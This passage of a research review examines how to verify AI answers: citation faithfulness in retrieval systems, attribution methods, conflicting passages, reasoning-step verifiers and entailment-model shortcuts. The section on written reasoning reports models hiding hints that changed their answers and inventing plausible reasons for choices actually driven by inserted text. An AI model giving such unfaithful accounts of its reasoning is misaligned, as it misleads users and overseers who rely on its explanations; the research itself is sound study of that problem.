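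A citation that moves to the altered document usually fails both the second and third conditions. The phrase "Emperor penguin" does not establish which penguin is the biggest, so an entailment verifier should reject the document. The experiment therefore mostly catches citations that a support check could also catch. It gives only indirect evidence about the case that most concerns supporters of this view, where the cited document supports the answer but the model did not use it.

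Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one dataset. They also assume that adding an irrelevant document does not change how the model arrives at its answer, and say that confirming this would require looking inside the model.

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and added a control. They measured how often the model cites the document without the planted phrase, and subtracted:

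attributable rate = P(cited, with the phrase) − P(cited, without the phrase).

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

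When they planted four words in a relevant document that the model had not cited, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the studies used different models and chose phrases differently. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every attempt, while Wallat and colleagues left out answers that no longer contained the phrase.

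The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Counting any citation of the altered document would have given rates of 79–90%, but the model cited these documents every time even without the phrase, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected documents it already cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, the attributable rate was 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues also tied their count to the phrase, so their 55% mostly avoids this problem, but they had no control to compare it with.

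Khan and Bhuyan mention another interpretation of their results. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words, so the model could have been following that instruction when it cited the passage. This is hard to accept in the Heath Ledger case, because the four words end before naming a role. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each interpretation applies.

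Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. None was detectably better than the original model at citing what it had used, and one was slightly worse on one dataset. This fits the pattern that training for correct answers does not teach a model to have grounds for them. But Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

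### Removing passages and measuring influence

A more direct test is to remove or alter the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Suppose an investigator replaces "Berlin" with "Bonn" in the document about Germany's capital. If the model now answers "Bonn", it is using the document. If it still answers "Berlin", it may never have used the document, or it may have relied on what it learned in training only because the altered document contradicted it. Removing one passage is also inconclusive if another contains the same information.

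Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get more information by removing many different combinations of sentences. Let v be a list with a 1 for each sentence that stays in the text and a 0 for each one removed, and let f(v) be the probability that the model gives its original answer from what remains. ContextCite measures f(v) for a few dozen random combinations and fits the formula

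log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

The weight w of each sentence is its influence on the answer. The fitting method favours solutions with mostly zero weights, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 combinations were enough for a 98-sentence text.

Fitting weights to different combinations of sentences can identify sources that removing one sentence at a time would miss. Suppose two sentences each give the answer, and the model repeats its answer with a probability of 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing just one changes nothing, so neither would seem to have any influence. The best fit across all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of about 2.2, which correctly identifies both as sources. The formula still predicts the individual probabilities badly, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues list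 repeated information as a likely cause of failure.

ContextCite distinguishes sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, a search for support may find nothing, but ContextCite should identify the misread sentence. If the model could have answered without the source, a supporting sentence may get a ContextCite score near zero.

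Knowing which sentences influenced a model's answer can help even someone who only wants correct answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, its responses predicted which answers were correct much better than when it was given the full text.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe MIRAGE, which first compares the model's probabilities for the next word or word fragment at each point in the answer, with and without the passages. A large difference means that the passages affected that part of the answer. MIRAGE then uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in the input would change the output, to find which words in the passages were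 responsible. MIRAGE requires access to the model's internal values, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Qi and colleagues present one case as a success for MIRAGE over an entailment model. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. The document it cited says that entering the code stops the siren after a false alarm. The entailment model wrongly accepted the document as support, while MIRAGE did not link the sentence to any document.

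MIRAGE is meant to find what influenced the answer, and the document seems a likely source for the sentence about the code and keypad. The model may have read the document and garbled it, in which case MIRAGE missed the influence, though it was right if its task was to judge support. The main tests of MIRAGE have a similar weakness, because they compared it with human annotators who had judged whether documents supported the answers. Its best version agreed with them 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an entailment model with machine translation. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this measures plausibility. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a more suitable test. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original answer became.

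van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that no test based only on inputs and outputs can settle whether a citation is faithful. They looked inside Llama-3.1-8B as it answered simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones controlled the citation. The values at the word "Uganda" in the question were enough to restore or remove it, although the question was the same in both runs. The model seemed to be registering that the same name occurred in the document and the question.

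The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the parts of the model that promoted citation, they restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. This is good evidence that, in this model, citing is partly separate from producing the answer. It does not show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken "Kampala" from the document even if name matching determined whether it cited that document.

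Each method thus detects a somewhat different kind of influence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Anyone who claims that a citation is faithful should therefore name the test the citation passed.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

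Conflicting evidence shows more clearly what a model relied on, because its memory and the text then lead to different answers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested fifteen systems. They first asked each system the questions without any documents and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then edited one statement in a supporting passage so that it supported a particular false answer, and counted how often the system gave that answer. In one case, a passage edited to support "Uncharted" led a model to abandon its correct answer, "Tomb Raider".

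They used two instructions. The strict one told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the soft one let it overrule them using its own knowledge. The table shows how often the systems adopted the false answer on TriviaQA, averaged over three versions of the passage with the answer near the beginning, middle or end.

| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
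|---|---|---|
| Seven models reached through an online service, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each system had its own set of questions that it could answer without documents. The effect of the instruction is clearer, because each system answered the same questions with and without it. People checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found that 88.1% met all the requirements, such as supporting the false answer and not revealing the right one. Excluding the faulty passages made the effect of the instruction slightly larger.

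When a system switches from a correct answer to the false one in the passage, it has almost certainly used the passage. If it cited the passage, the citation would meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions: the document is in the context, supports the statement, and influenced it. An entailment verifier would accept the answer too. So a faithful citation does not make an answer true, and telling a model to rely more on its documents can make it less accurate when the documents are wrong.

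The other 78% of cases under the strict instruction do not show that the stronger models ignored the passage. Some of those answers were neither the right answer nor the planted one. A model may also use a passage that agrees with its memory and distrust one that does not.

A wrong answer in the conversation can also lead a model to answer incorrectly despite having an accurate passage. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models passages containing the right answer, with and without a wrong answer the same model had given earlier. Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points when the conversation included the wrong answer, stated confidently, and by 32.9 points when a user insisted on it. The passages were identical in each comparison, so knowing which text a model had received was not enough to predict its answer.

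### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

Readers may take a reasoning model's written steps as an account of how it decided. Researchers have tested such accounts by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but isn't mentioned in the written steps, the account is missing something that affected the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the earlier experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models biased prompts, such as ones in which a supposed expert suggested an answer. The bias influenced the models' answers, but they did not mention it in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

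Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

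These rates depend partly on how researchers measure them. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A model that doesn't mention a hint may also have considered the suggested option because of the hint and then found good reasons to choose it. In that case, its written account is incomplete but not false.

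Hints that lead to the right answer are the closest case to being right for the wrong reason. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader who saw a correct answer with a tidy derivation would rarely have learned that the model had been given a hint. This does not settle whether the steps in such a derivation are valid.

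Written reasoning can still affect the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models as though the models had written them. Some questions asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without an inserted sentence, the models almost always included the expected item, here Albert Einstein. With a sentence telling the model to avoid Einstein because it hated humans, or giving a similar reason for other lists, the expected item appeared in only 26.4% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and about 8% of answers from each of the two Qwen models.

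Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason in 5.1% of cases, and the two Qwen models gave it in 17.9% and 1.0%. More often, the models invented a respectable reason, such as wanting the list to cover diverse fields. When the inserted reasons were milder, the larger Qwen model gave them 70.9% of the time. So the reasoning a model writes before it answers can cause its answer, even though the explanation it gives afterwards may only be plausible.

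### When it matters what the model used

The main reply to this view is that a user who checks the source does not need to know how the model produced the answer. If a reliable document says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the user has good reason to believe it, whether the model used the document or relied on its training.

Wallat and colleagues answer that checking is difficult in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may rely on the citation instead. That is a fair point about how people use citations, but knowing that the model used a document would help these readers only if the model also interpreted it correctly. In the sentence about the alarm code, the model may well have used the document and misinterpreted it. Readers who cannot judge whether a document supports a claim need another person, or a good verifier, to do it.

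Whether the model used the evidence it shows matters more to someone who wants to predict what the system will do next. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of explanations, including understanding how a model will decide in future, finding which part of it caused an error, and persuading people that a decision was justified. A supporting passage can justify an answer even if the model didn't use it, but predicting decisions and tracing errors require knowing what actually caused the answer.

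Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a model learned this in training. When a customer asks, the model answers from memory and cites the current policy, which gives the same period, so the customer is not harmed. If the shop later shortens the period to 14 days, a model that reads the policy will give the new figure, but one that relies on memory may still answer 30. Checking whether past answers were supported would not have revealed this risk beforehand, but testing the model on an altered copy of the policy could have. A verifier that checks each new answer could still catch the mistake before it reaches customers, but the system would be unable to answer the question.

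## The view that every step of the reasoning must be sound

Many systems now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can use good evidence and reach a correct answer, yet make mistakes in the steps between. Some researchers therefore want verifiers to check each step as well as the answer.

Suppose a teacher buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6. A model works out how many are left:

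1. 3 × 12 = 38, so the teacher has 38 pencils.
2. 38 − 6 = 30, so 30 are left.

The correct answer is 30, but both equations are false. The first result is 2 too high, and the second subtraction takes away 2 too many.

Mistakes can also cancel out when the steps state facts. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model says Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The conclusion follows from these figures, but it is wrong because the Texas figure is wrong. If the model had concluded from the same figures that California has more people, a logical error would have cancelled the factual one and made the answer correct.

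Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* why reasoning errors that still lead to right answers deserve special attention. A program with an answer key can easily discard solutions that end in a wrong answer, but it will accept those that reach the right answer through bad steps. For a student who wants to learn the method, the steps matter at least as much as the answer.

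### Verifiers trained on answers and verifiers trained on steps

An answer-level verifier judges only whether the final answer is correct. A step-level verifier examines the reasoning. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines the step-level verifier's task as finding the first faulty step, if there is one.

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, compared two ways to train a verifier on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Both verifiers gave a score after every step, but they learned from different labels:

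- *Final-answer labels*: every step counts as correct if the solution ends in the right answer, and as incorrect if it does not.
- *Step labels*: a person finds the first step with a major mistake. The steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

In the pencil example, both steps would be correct under the final-answer labels and incorrect under the step labels. But a program can produce any number of final-answer labels, while step labels require human annotators. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions after discarding about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

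Final-answer labels have the same flaw as Chen and colleagues' training pairs, in which a premise counted as sufficient whenever the answer was correct. Yet the verifier trained on final-answer labels matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the verifier than working out the final answer. They also warn that this result may not hold in subjects other than maths, because wrong steps may lead to the right answer more often there. It seems especially doubtful for yes-or-no questions, whose answers are easy to guess.

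### How often correct answers have faulty steps

Uesato and colleagues then measured how often a correct answer came with a faulty step. Their 70-billion-parameter models wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a verifier chose among them. People read 200 solutions from each system that had reached the correct answer.

| How the model learned to solve problems | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
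|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Reward for final answers | Verifier trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitation of written solutions | Verifier trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitation of written solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

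The lower end of each range counts only faults that both raters found, and the upper end counts those that either rater found. With a majority vote, the two kinds of training gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the model rewarded for final answers produced faulty steps far more often. The raters disagreed so much that the size of this difference is uncertain. Adding a verifier helped a lot, and the kind of verifier made little difference.

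The step-trained verifier also helped the system choose which problems to answer. When the system declined the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later reported that a step-trained verifier was much more reliable than an answer-trained one, but said it was unknown how far this would extend beyond maths.

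Newer models still give correct answers with faulty reasoning, at least in code auditing. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, asked models whether fragments of C and C++ code contained certain errors, such as using memory after releasing it. In one fragment, the program releases an entry and then tries to print its name. A model correctly identified the type of error but put it in the wrong place, because it relied on an outdated comment saying that an earlier function released the entry. An engineer who trusted the explanation would repair the wrong line and leave the real fault in the code.

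To detect such mistakes, Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a structured record of the variables involved, each operation on them, and the resulting changes. Their checker, VERA, compared the record with the code, mostly using fixed rules. The table shows how often the records failed each check. They almost never failed a further check, which looked for reliance on code that can never run.

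| Check | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The record lists the right variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Every step belongs to a path the model has described | 23% | 22% |
| The steps leave out no listed operation on a variable they follow | 31% | 31% |
| The changes match the code and occur in the right order | 39% | 39% |
| The verdict agrees with the recorded steps | 64% | 59% |

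Hu and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict does not guarantee correct reasoning. The two columns may be nearly equal because the models were close to guessing. In a smaller audit of 64 pairs of faulty and repaired functions, four models gave the right verdict only 46–60% of the time. If verdicts are little better than chance, correct ones will come with flawed explanations about as often as incorrect ones. These rates are therefore a poor guide to tasks that models do well.

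The abstract also reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but this figure isn't in the audit's table. The table shows unverifiable claims in 19–34% of explanations, depending on the model, and counts explanations for correct and incorrect verdicts together.

### Testing each step for entailment

Entailment can express what it means for a step to be sound. Let E be the evidence, Q the question, and s₁, s₂, … the steps. Step sᵢ is sound if

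E, Q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁ together entail sᵢ.

The new step is the hypothesis, and everything before it is the premise. A false step can therefore make a later one look sound. The claim that Texas has more people follows from the two population figures, so a verifier has to compare those figures with the evidence to find the error.

Jacovi and colleagues divide the premise according to what a step does. They compare a step that introduces a fact with an outside source, and a step that draws a conclusion with the question and the earlier steps. Their dataset, REVEAL, applies this scheme to 1,002 answers that three language models wrote to 704 questions, some of them from MuSiQue. Annotators gave each step up to three judgements:

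- *Relevance*: does the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step does not make the reasoning wrong.
- *Attribution*: does a Wikipedia paragraph fully support the facts in the step, partly support them, contradict them, or do none of these?
- *Logical correctness*: does the conclusion follow from the question and the earlier steps, if their facts are true?

Almost all the steps (98.6%) were relevant, and 87.5% of the logical steps were correct, but the evidence fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps. At least one step lacked full support in 77.3% of the answers, and 18.5% of the answers had an error in logic. These figures include wrong answers, so they do not measure how often a correct answer had bad reasoning.

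Jacovi and colleagues then tested several verifiers on the same steps. They averaged the F1 scores of the labels so that a verifier could not score well just by always choosing the most common label. The attribution column below shows scores for the simpler task of deciding whether a paragraph fully supports a step.

| Verifier | Attribution | Logical correctness |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 |
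| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

When judging relevance, the language models simply gave the most common label, so they could not identify the few irrelevant steps. The entailment model was the best at attribution and the worst at logic. About 80% of the logical steps in this test were correct, so a program that approved all of them would score about 44, only slightly less than the entailment model. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims did not prepare the entailment model for more complex logic. The language models had the opposite weakness of approving too many faulty steps.

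Checking each step separately and combining the results worked better than asking for a single verdict on the whole answer, raising PaLM 2's score from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3's from 35.6 to 71.9. But the verifiers still did badly at recognising fully sound answers, probably in part because their mistakes on individual steps accumulate. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will reject 27% of sound three-step answers (1 − 0.9³).

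### When every equation is true

A computer algebra program can check arithmetic far more reliably than a language model, and it would reject both steps of the pencil solution. It would miss most of the errors in Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, which tested LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, on GSM8K. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. She earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18, but the model wrote:

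16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82.

All four equations are true, but nothing in the problem justifies multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. Of the model's wrong answers, 67.1% contained no false equation. Hegde's detector also checked whether the model had used the numbers in the question and computed the requested quantity. It flagged only 12% of the wrong answers that came from a badly chosen plan, but 18.3% of correct answers.

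An entailment test could in principle catch the mistake with the eggs, because the question does not entail that Janet has 48 of them. But the test would have to treat the first step as a claim about eggs, not just about numbers, and REVEAL's verifiers did worst on this kind of logical judgement.

Hegde also calculated when acting on a detector's warnings is worthwhile. Suppose the system replaces every flagged answer with a second attempt. Let π be the detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that the second attempt corrects, and D the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. With N flagged answers, the number of correct answers changes by

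N[πR − (1 − π)D],

which is positive only if π > D / (R + D).

In the test, the detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 correct. Second attempts corrected 58 of the wrong answers and made 50 of the correct ones wrong, so R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%. At those rates, precision had to exceed 85.9% for second attempts to produce a net gain. It was 87.6%, and the system gained only eight correct answers out of 1,319 questions, which is not statistically significant. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same number of second attempts would have gained about 66.

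The required precision depends heavily on the model. If second attempts corrected 60% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of correct ones, any precision above about 14% would be enough. Better feedback also helps. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) checked equations while three newer models were still writing. When an equation was false, the system showed the model the faulty line and let it continue from there. Accuracy on 2,700 symbolic maths problems rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The method misses misread questions and badly chosen plans, but these gains show that a partial check can be useful when it identifies the faulty line.

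Hegde's calculation is also based only on the final answer. By that measure the pencil solution is correct, so flagging it could only do harm. A calculation that required sound reasoning would have to count a correct answer with faulty steps as a failure, and the second attempt as a success only if it also corrected the steps.

### Whether language models notice a bad explanation

Checking a plan, unlike checking arithmetic, usually takes a person or a language model. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models could recognise faulty explanations they had written themselves. They asked each model to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation as if it were right. In one of their examples, the answer to 2 + 2 is "4", but the explanation is that two and two make five after carrying a unit. In a separate prompt, they asked the same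 model whether the response had a correct answer but incorrect or misleading reasoning.

On average, the models answered yes 79% of the time. GPT-4o always did, while GPT-5 did so only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. A "no" does not prove that the model missed an error, because it may have failed to write a wrong explanation, and nobody checked the explanations independently. A model that tends to answer yes would also score well without detecting any errors. That tendency can't explain the whole result, because the models answered yes only 46% of the time in a similar test with incomplete explanations.

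Models may be particularly poor judges of their own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied answer-level verification, in which a model judges whether an answer is correct. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models. They measured a verifier's benefit by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were correct. This benefit was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from an unrelated model family.

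The code-auditing study used judges from different providers than the models under test, but the judges still missed many errors. When VERA found an error in a structured record, a judge that read the model's ordinary explanation reported no error in 87% of cases. This figure overstates how often the judges missed errors if some of the errors were only in the record.

Hu and colleagues ran a fairer test by inserting errors into the records and giving the same records to VERA and the judges. VERA found every change to the order of operations. GPT-4.1 found between none and half of these errors, depending on the type of bug, and DeepSeek-V3 found 62–91%. Mistral Large found them all, but in another part of the test it reported nonexistent errors in up to 26% of records. So a language model can judge some kinds of step well and others badly.

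### Faulty reasoning and faulty wording

A written step can also be incomplete or badly worded even when the answer has good grounds. Uesato and colleagues' example of a correct answer with faulty reasoning may be such a case. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly finds that he uses 6 a day and correctly multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, but between these steps it writes that "there are 2 days in a day".

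It is also hard to say when an explanation is complete. In an example from Mancoridis and Hitzig, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the answer is 11 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. They call this explanation incomplete because it does not rule out other divisors, such as 5. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the two checks are enough for a reader who knows this.

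REVEAL shows that reasoning steps are often true even when the evidence does not support them. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported factual steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those, the evidence was relevant, but a reader needed more knowledge or reasoning to confirm the step, such as knowing what the abbreviation ACM stands for. Another of the true steps said only "Brown", which was not enough to identify the basketball player Jaylen Brown.

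These cases are a good reason not to treat every rejected step as an error in reasoning, but the reasoning in the pencil solution is still wrong. One way to tell the difference is to correct the faulty step and see whether the rest still holds. Changing "2 days in a day" to "2 days in the period" requires no other change to the solution. Correcting 3 × 12 to 36 leaves a second mistake, because the next line still subtracts 6 from 38 and gets 30. In the code example, correcting the claim about the earlier function removes the model's only reason for its verdict.

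How much a step's wording matters depends on the user. A student may be confused by "2 days in a day" even if the model calculated correctly, while someone who only needs the number of masks is unaffected. A system that serves both can ask the model to rewrite a rejected step, check the new version, and withhold the answer only if the new version is also rejected. However, the rewritten steps may not describe how the model first reached the answer.

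## Can entailment models be trusted to judge support?

All four views depend at some point on deciding whether a text supports a statement, and researchers often leave that decision to an entailment model. The model may accept statements the text does not support or reject ones it does. It may also be right for the wrong reason, giving the correct verdict without properly comparing the statement with the text.

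### What the 2021 verifier got wrong

Chen and colleagues examined 300 of their verifier's errors by hand, 100 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0. They counted an error whenever the verifier rejected an answer that matched the gold answer or accepted one that did not. They sorted the errors into seven categories by cause. The table merges two of these, errors in writing the hypothesis and errors in rewriting the premise.

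| Decision | Cause | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer | Inadequate passage | 23 | 42 | 2 |
| | Evidence elsewhere in the passage | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| | Real entailment mistake | 39 | 14 | 56 |
| | Faulty hypothesis or premise | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| | *Total* | 77 | 74 | 69 |
| Accepted a "wrong" answer | Different wording of the gold answer | 3 | 13 | 7 |
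| | Gold answers wrong or incomplete | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| | Real entailment mistake | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| | Faulty hypothesis or premise | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | *Total* | 23 | 26 | 31 |

The 67 cases in the first row, such as the CPU example, are right answers for the wrong reason. The verifier rejected them, as Chen and colleagues want it to, but each rejection counted against it because the answer matched the gold answer.

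Many of the acceptances were not mistakes either. In 49 of the 80, the answer was acceptable, but the gold answer was worded slightly differently, as with "Branson, Missouri" instead of "Branson", or the gold list was wrong or incomplete. If the passages supported those 49 answers, the verifier was right in 116 of the 300 cases, including 66 of the 100 from TriviaQA. Another 31 rejections, like that of Roxette, were right about the sentence that contained the answer but wrong about the passage as a whole.

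Inadequate passages are rare in SQuAD 2.0 because its annotators worked from the paragraph itself, while the passages in the other two datasets came from searches.

The more worrying cases are the 109 rejections and 26 acceptances that Chen and colleagues blame on the entailment model itself. One question was what resulted from the development of Florida's railroads. According to the premise, Henry Flagler built a railroad along the east coast, and towns and farms grew up along the line. The verifier rejected an answer that repeated this almost word for word, perhaps because the premise only implies that the railroad was the cause. Another question was who the brother of "Darrell" is in the television series *The Walking Dead*. In the premise, Merle Dixon has a younger brother, Daryl. The QA model answered "Daryl", and the verifier accepted the statement that Daryl is Darrell's brother.

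The table covers only the verifier's errors, with 100 sampled from each dataset regardless of how many answers the verifier judged. If it was wrong about 10% of the answers to Natural Questions, the 23 inadequate passages it caught would amount to 2.3% of all answers. If it was wrong about 30%, they would amount to 6.9%. The sample also can't show what share of unsupported answers the verifier catches, because it leaves out correct answers that the verifier accepted. The 56 real mistakes on SQuAD 2.0 don't show that the verifier does worst on that dataset. Few of its passages are inadequate, so other causes account for more of the 100 errors.

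All three authors took part in labelling the errors, and they measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.78, so they achieved 78% of the possible improvement over chance. When they disagreed, it was usually about closely related categories, such as an inadequate passage and one with the evidence elsewhere. That distinction matters, because it decides whether a rejection was right for a user who can see the whole passage. They were also judging their own system, so an independent check would be useful.

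### Guessing the label without the premise

NLI models learn from labelled pairs, and the largest collections came from crowd workers. For both MNLI and its predecessor, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), each worker saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits often reveal the label.

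In one SNLI example, the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often made a detail vaguer for entailment, added a purpose for neutral, and added a negative word for contradiction. Their instructions may have encouraged some of this. The sample entailed hypothesis in the instructions turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both "animals" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment in the dataset.

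Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 54% of MNLI pairs, while always choosing the most common label would be right for roughly 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got similar results with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their network did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

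These results show that a model could ignore the premise and still do fairly well. To find out how much real NLI models relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. The gap suggests heavy reliance on the clues. But the clues are missing or misleading in the hard pairs, and 64.1% is far above chance, so the model was probably using the premise as well.

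These particular clues may do little harm in QA, where a hypothesis made from a question and an answer seldom contains "nobody" or an added purpose. SciTail, one of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, is closer to QA because its hypotheses come from science questions and their answers. Their model labelled 66.6% of SciTail's test pairs correctly without the premise, while always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 60.0%.

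One SciTail hypothesis is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes. A model that has learned this fact could label the hypothesis as entailed whatever the premise was. Poliak and colleagues allow that using world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. But it would be a serious fault in a verifier, which is meant to catch correct answers that the passage doesn't support. A verifier that had learned who plays the villain in *The Good Place* could accept "Ted Danson" with any passage.

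### Word overlap and the HANS test

A model can also read the premise and still take a shortcut, by treating a hypothesis as entailed because it repeats the premise's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test for this called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers three faulty rules that a model might have learned:

- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor."
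- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced."
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

A program generated the HANS pairs from templates, 10,000 for each rule. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of each rule's pairs but not in the other half. A model that follows the rule gets the first half right and the second half wrong.

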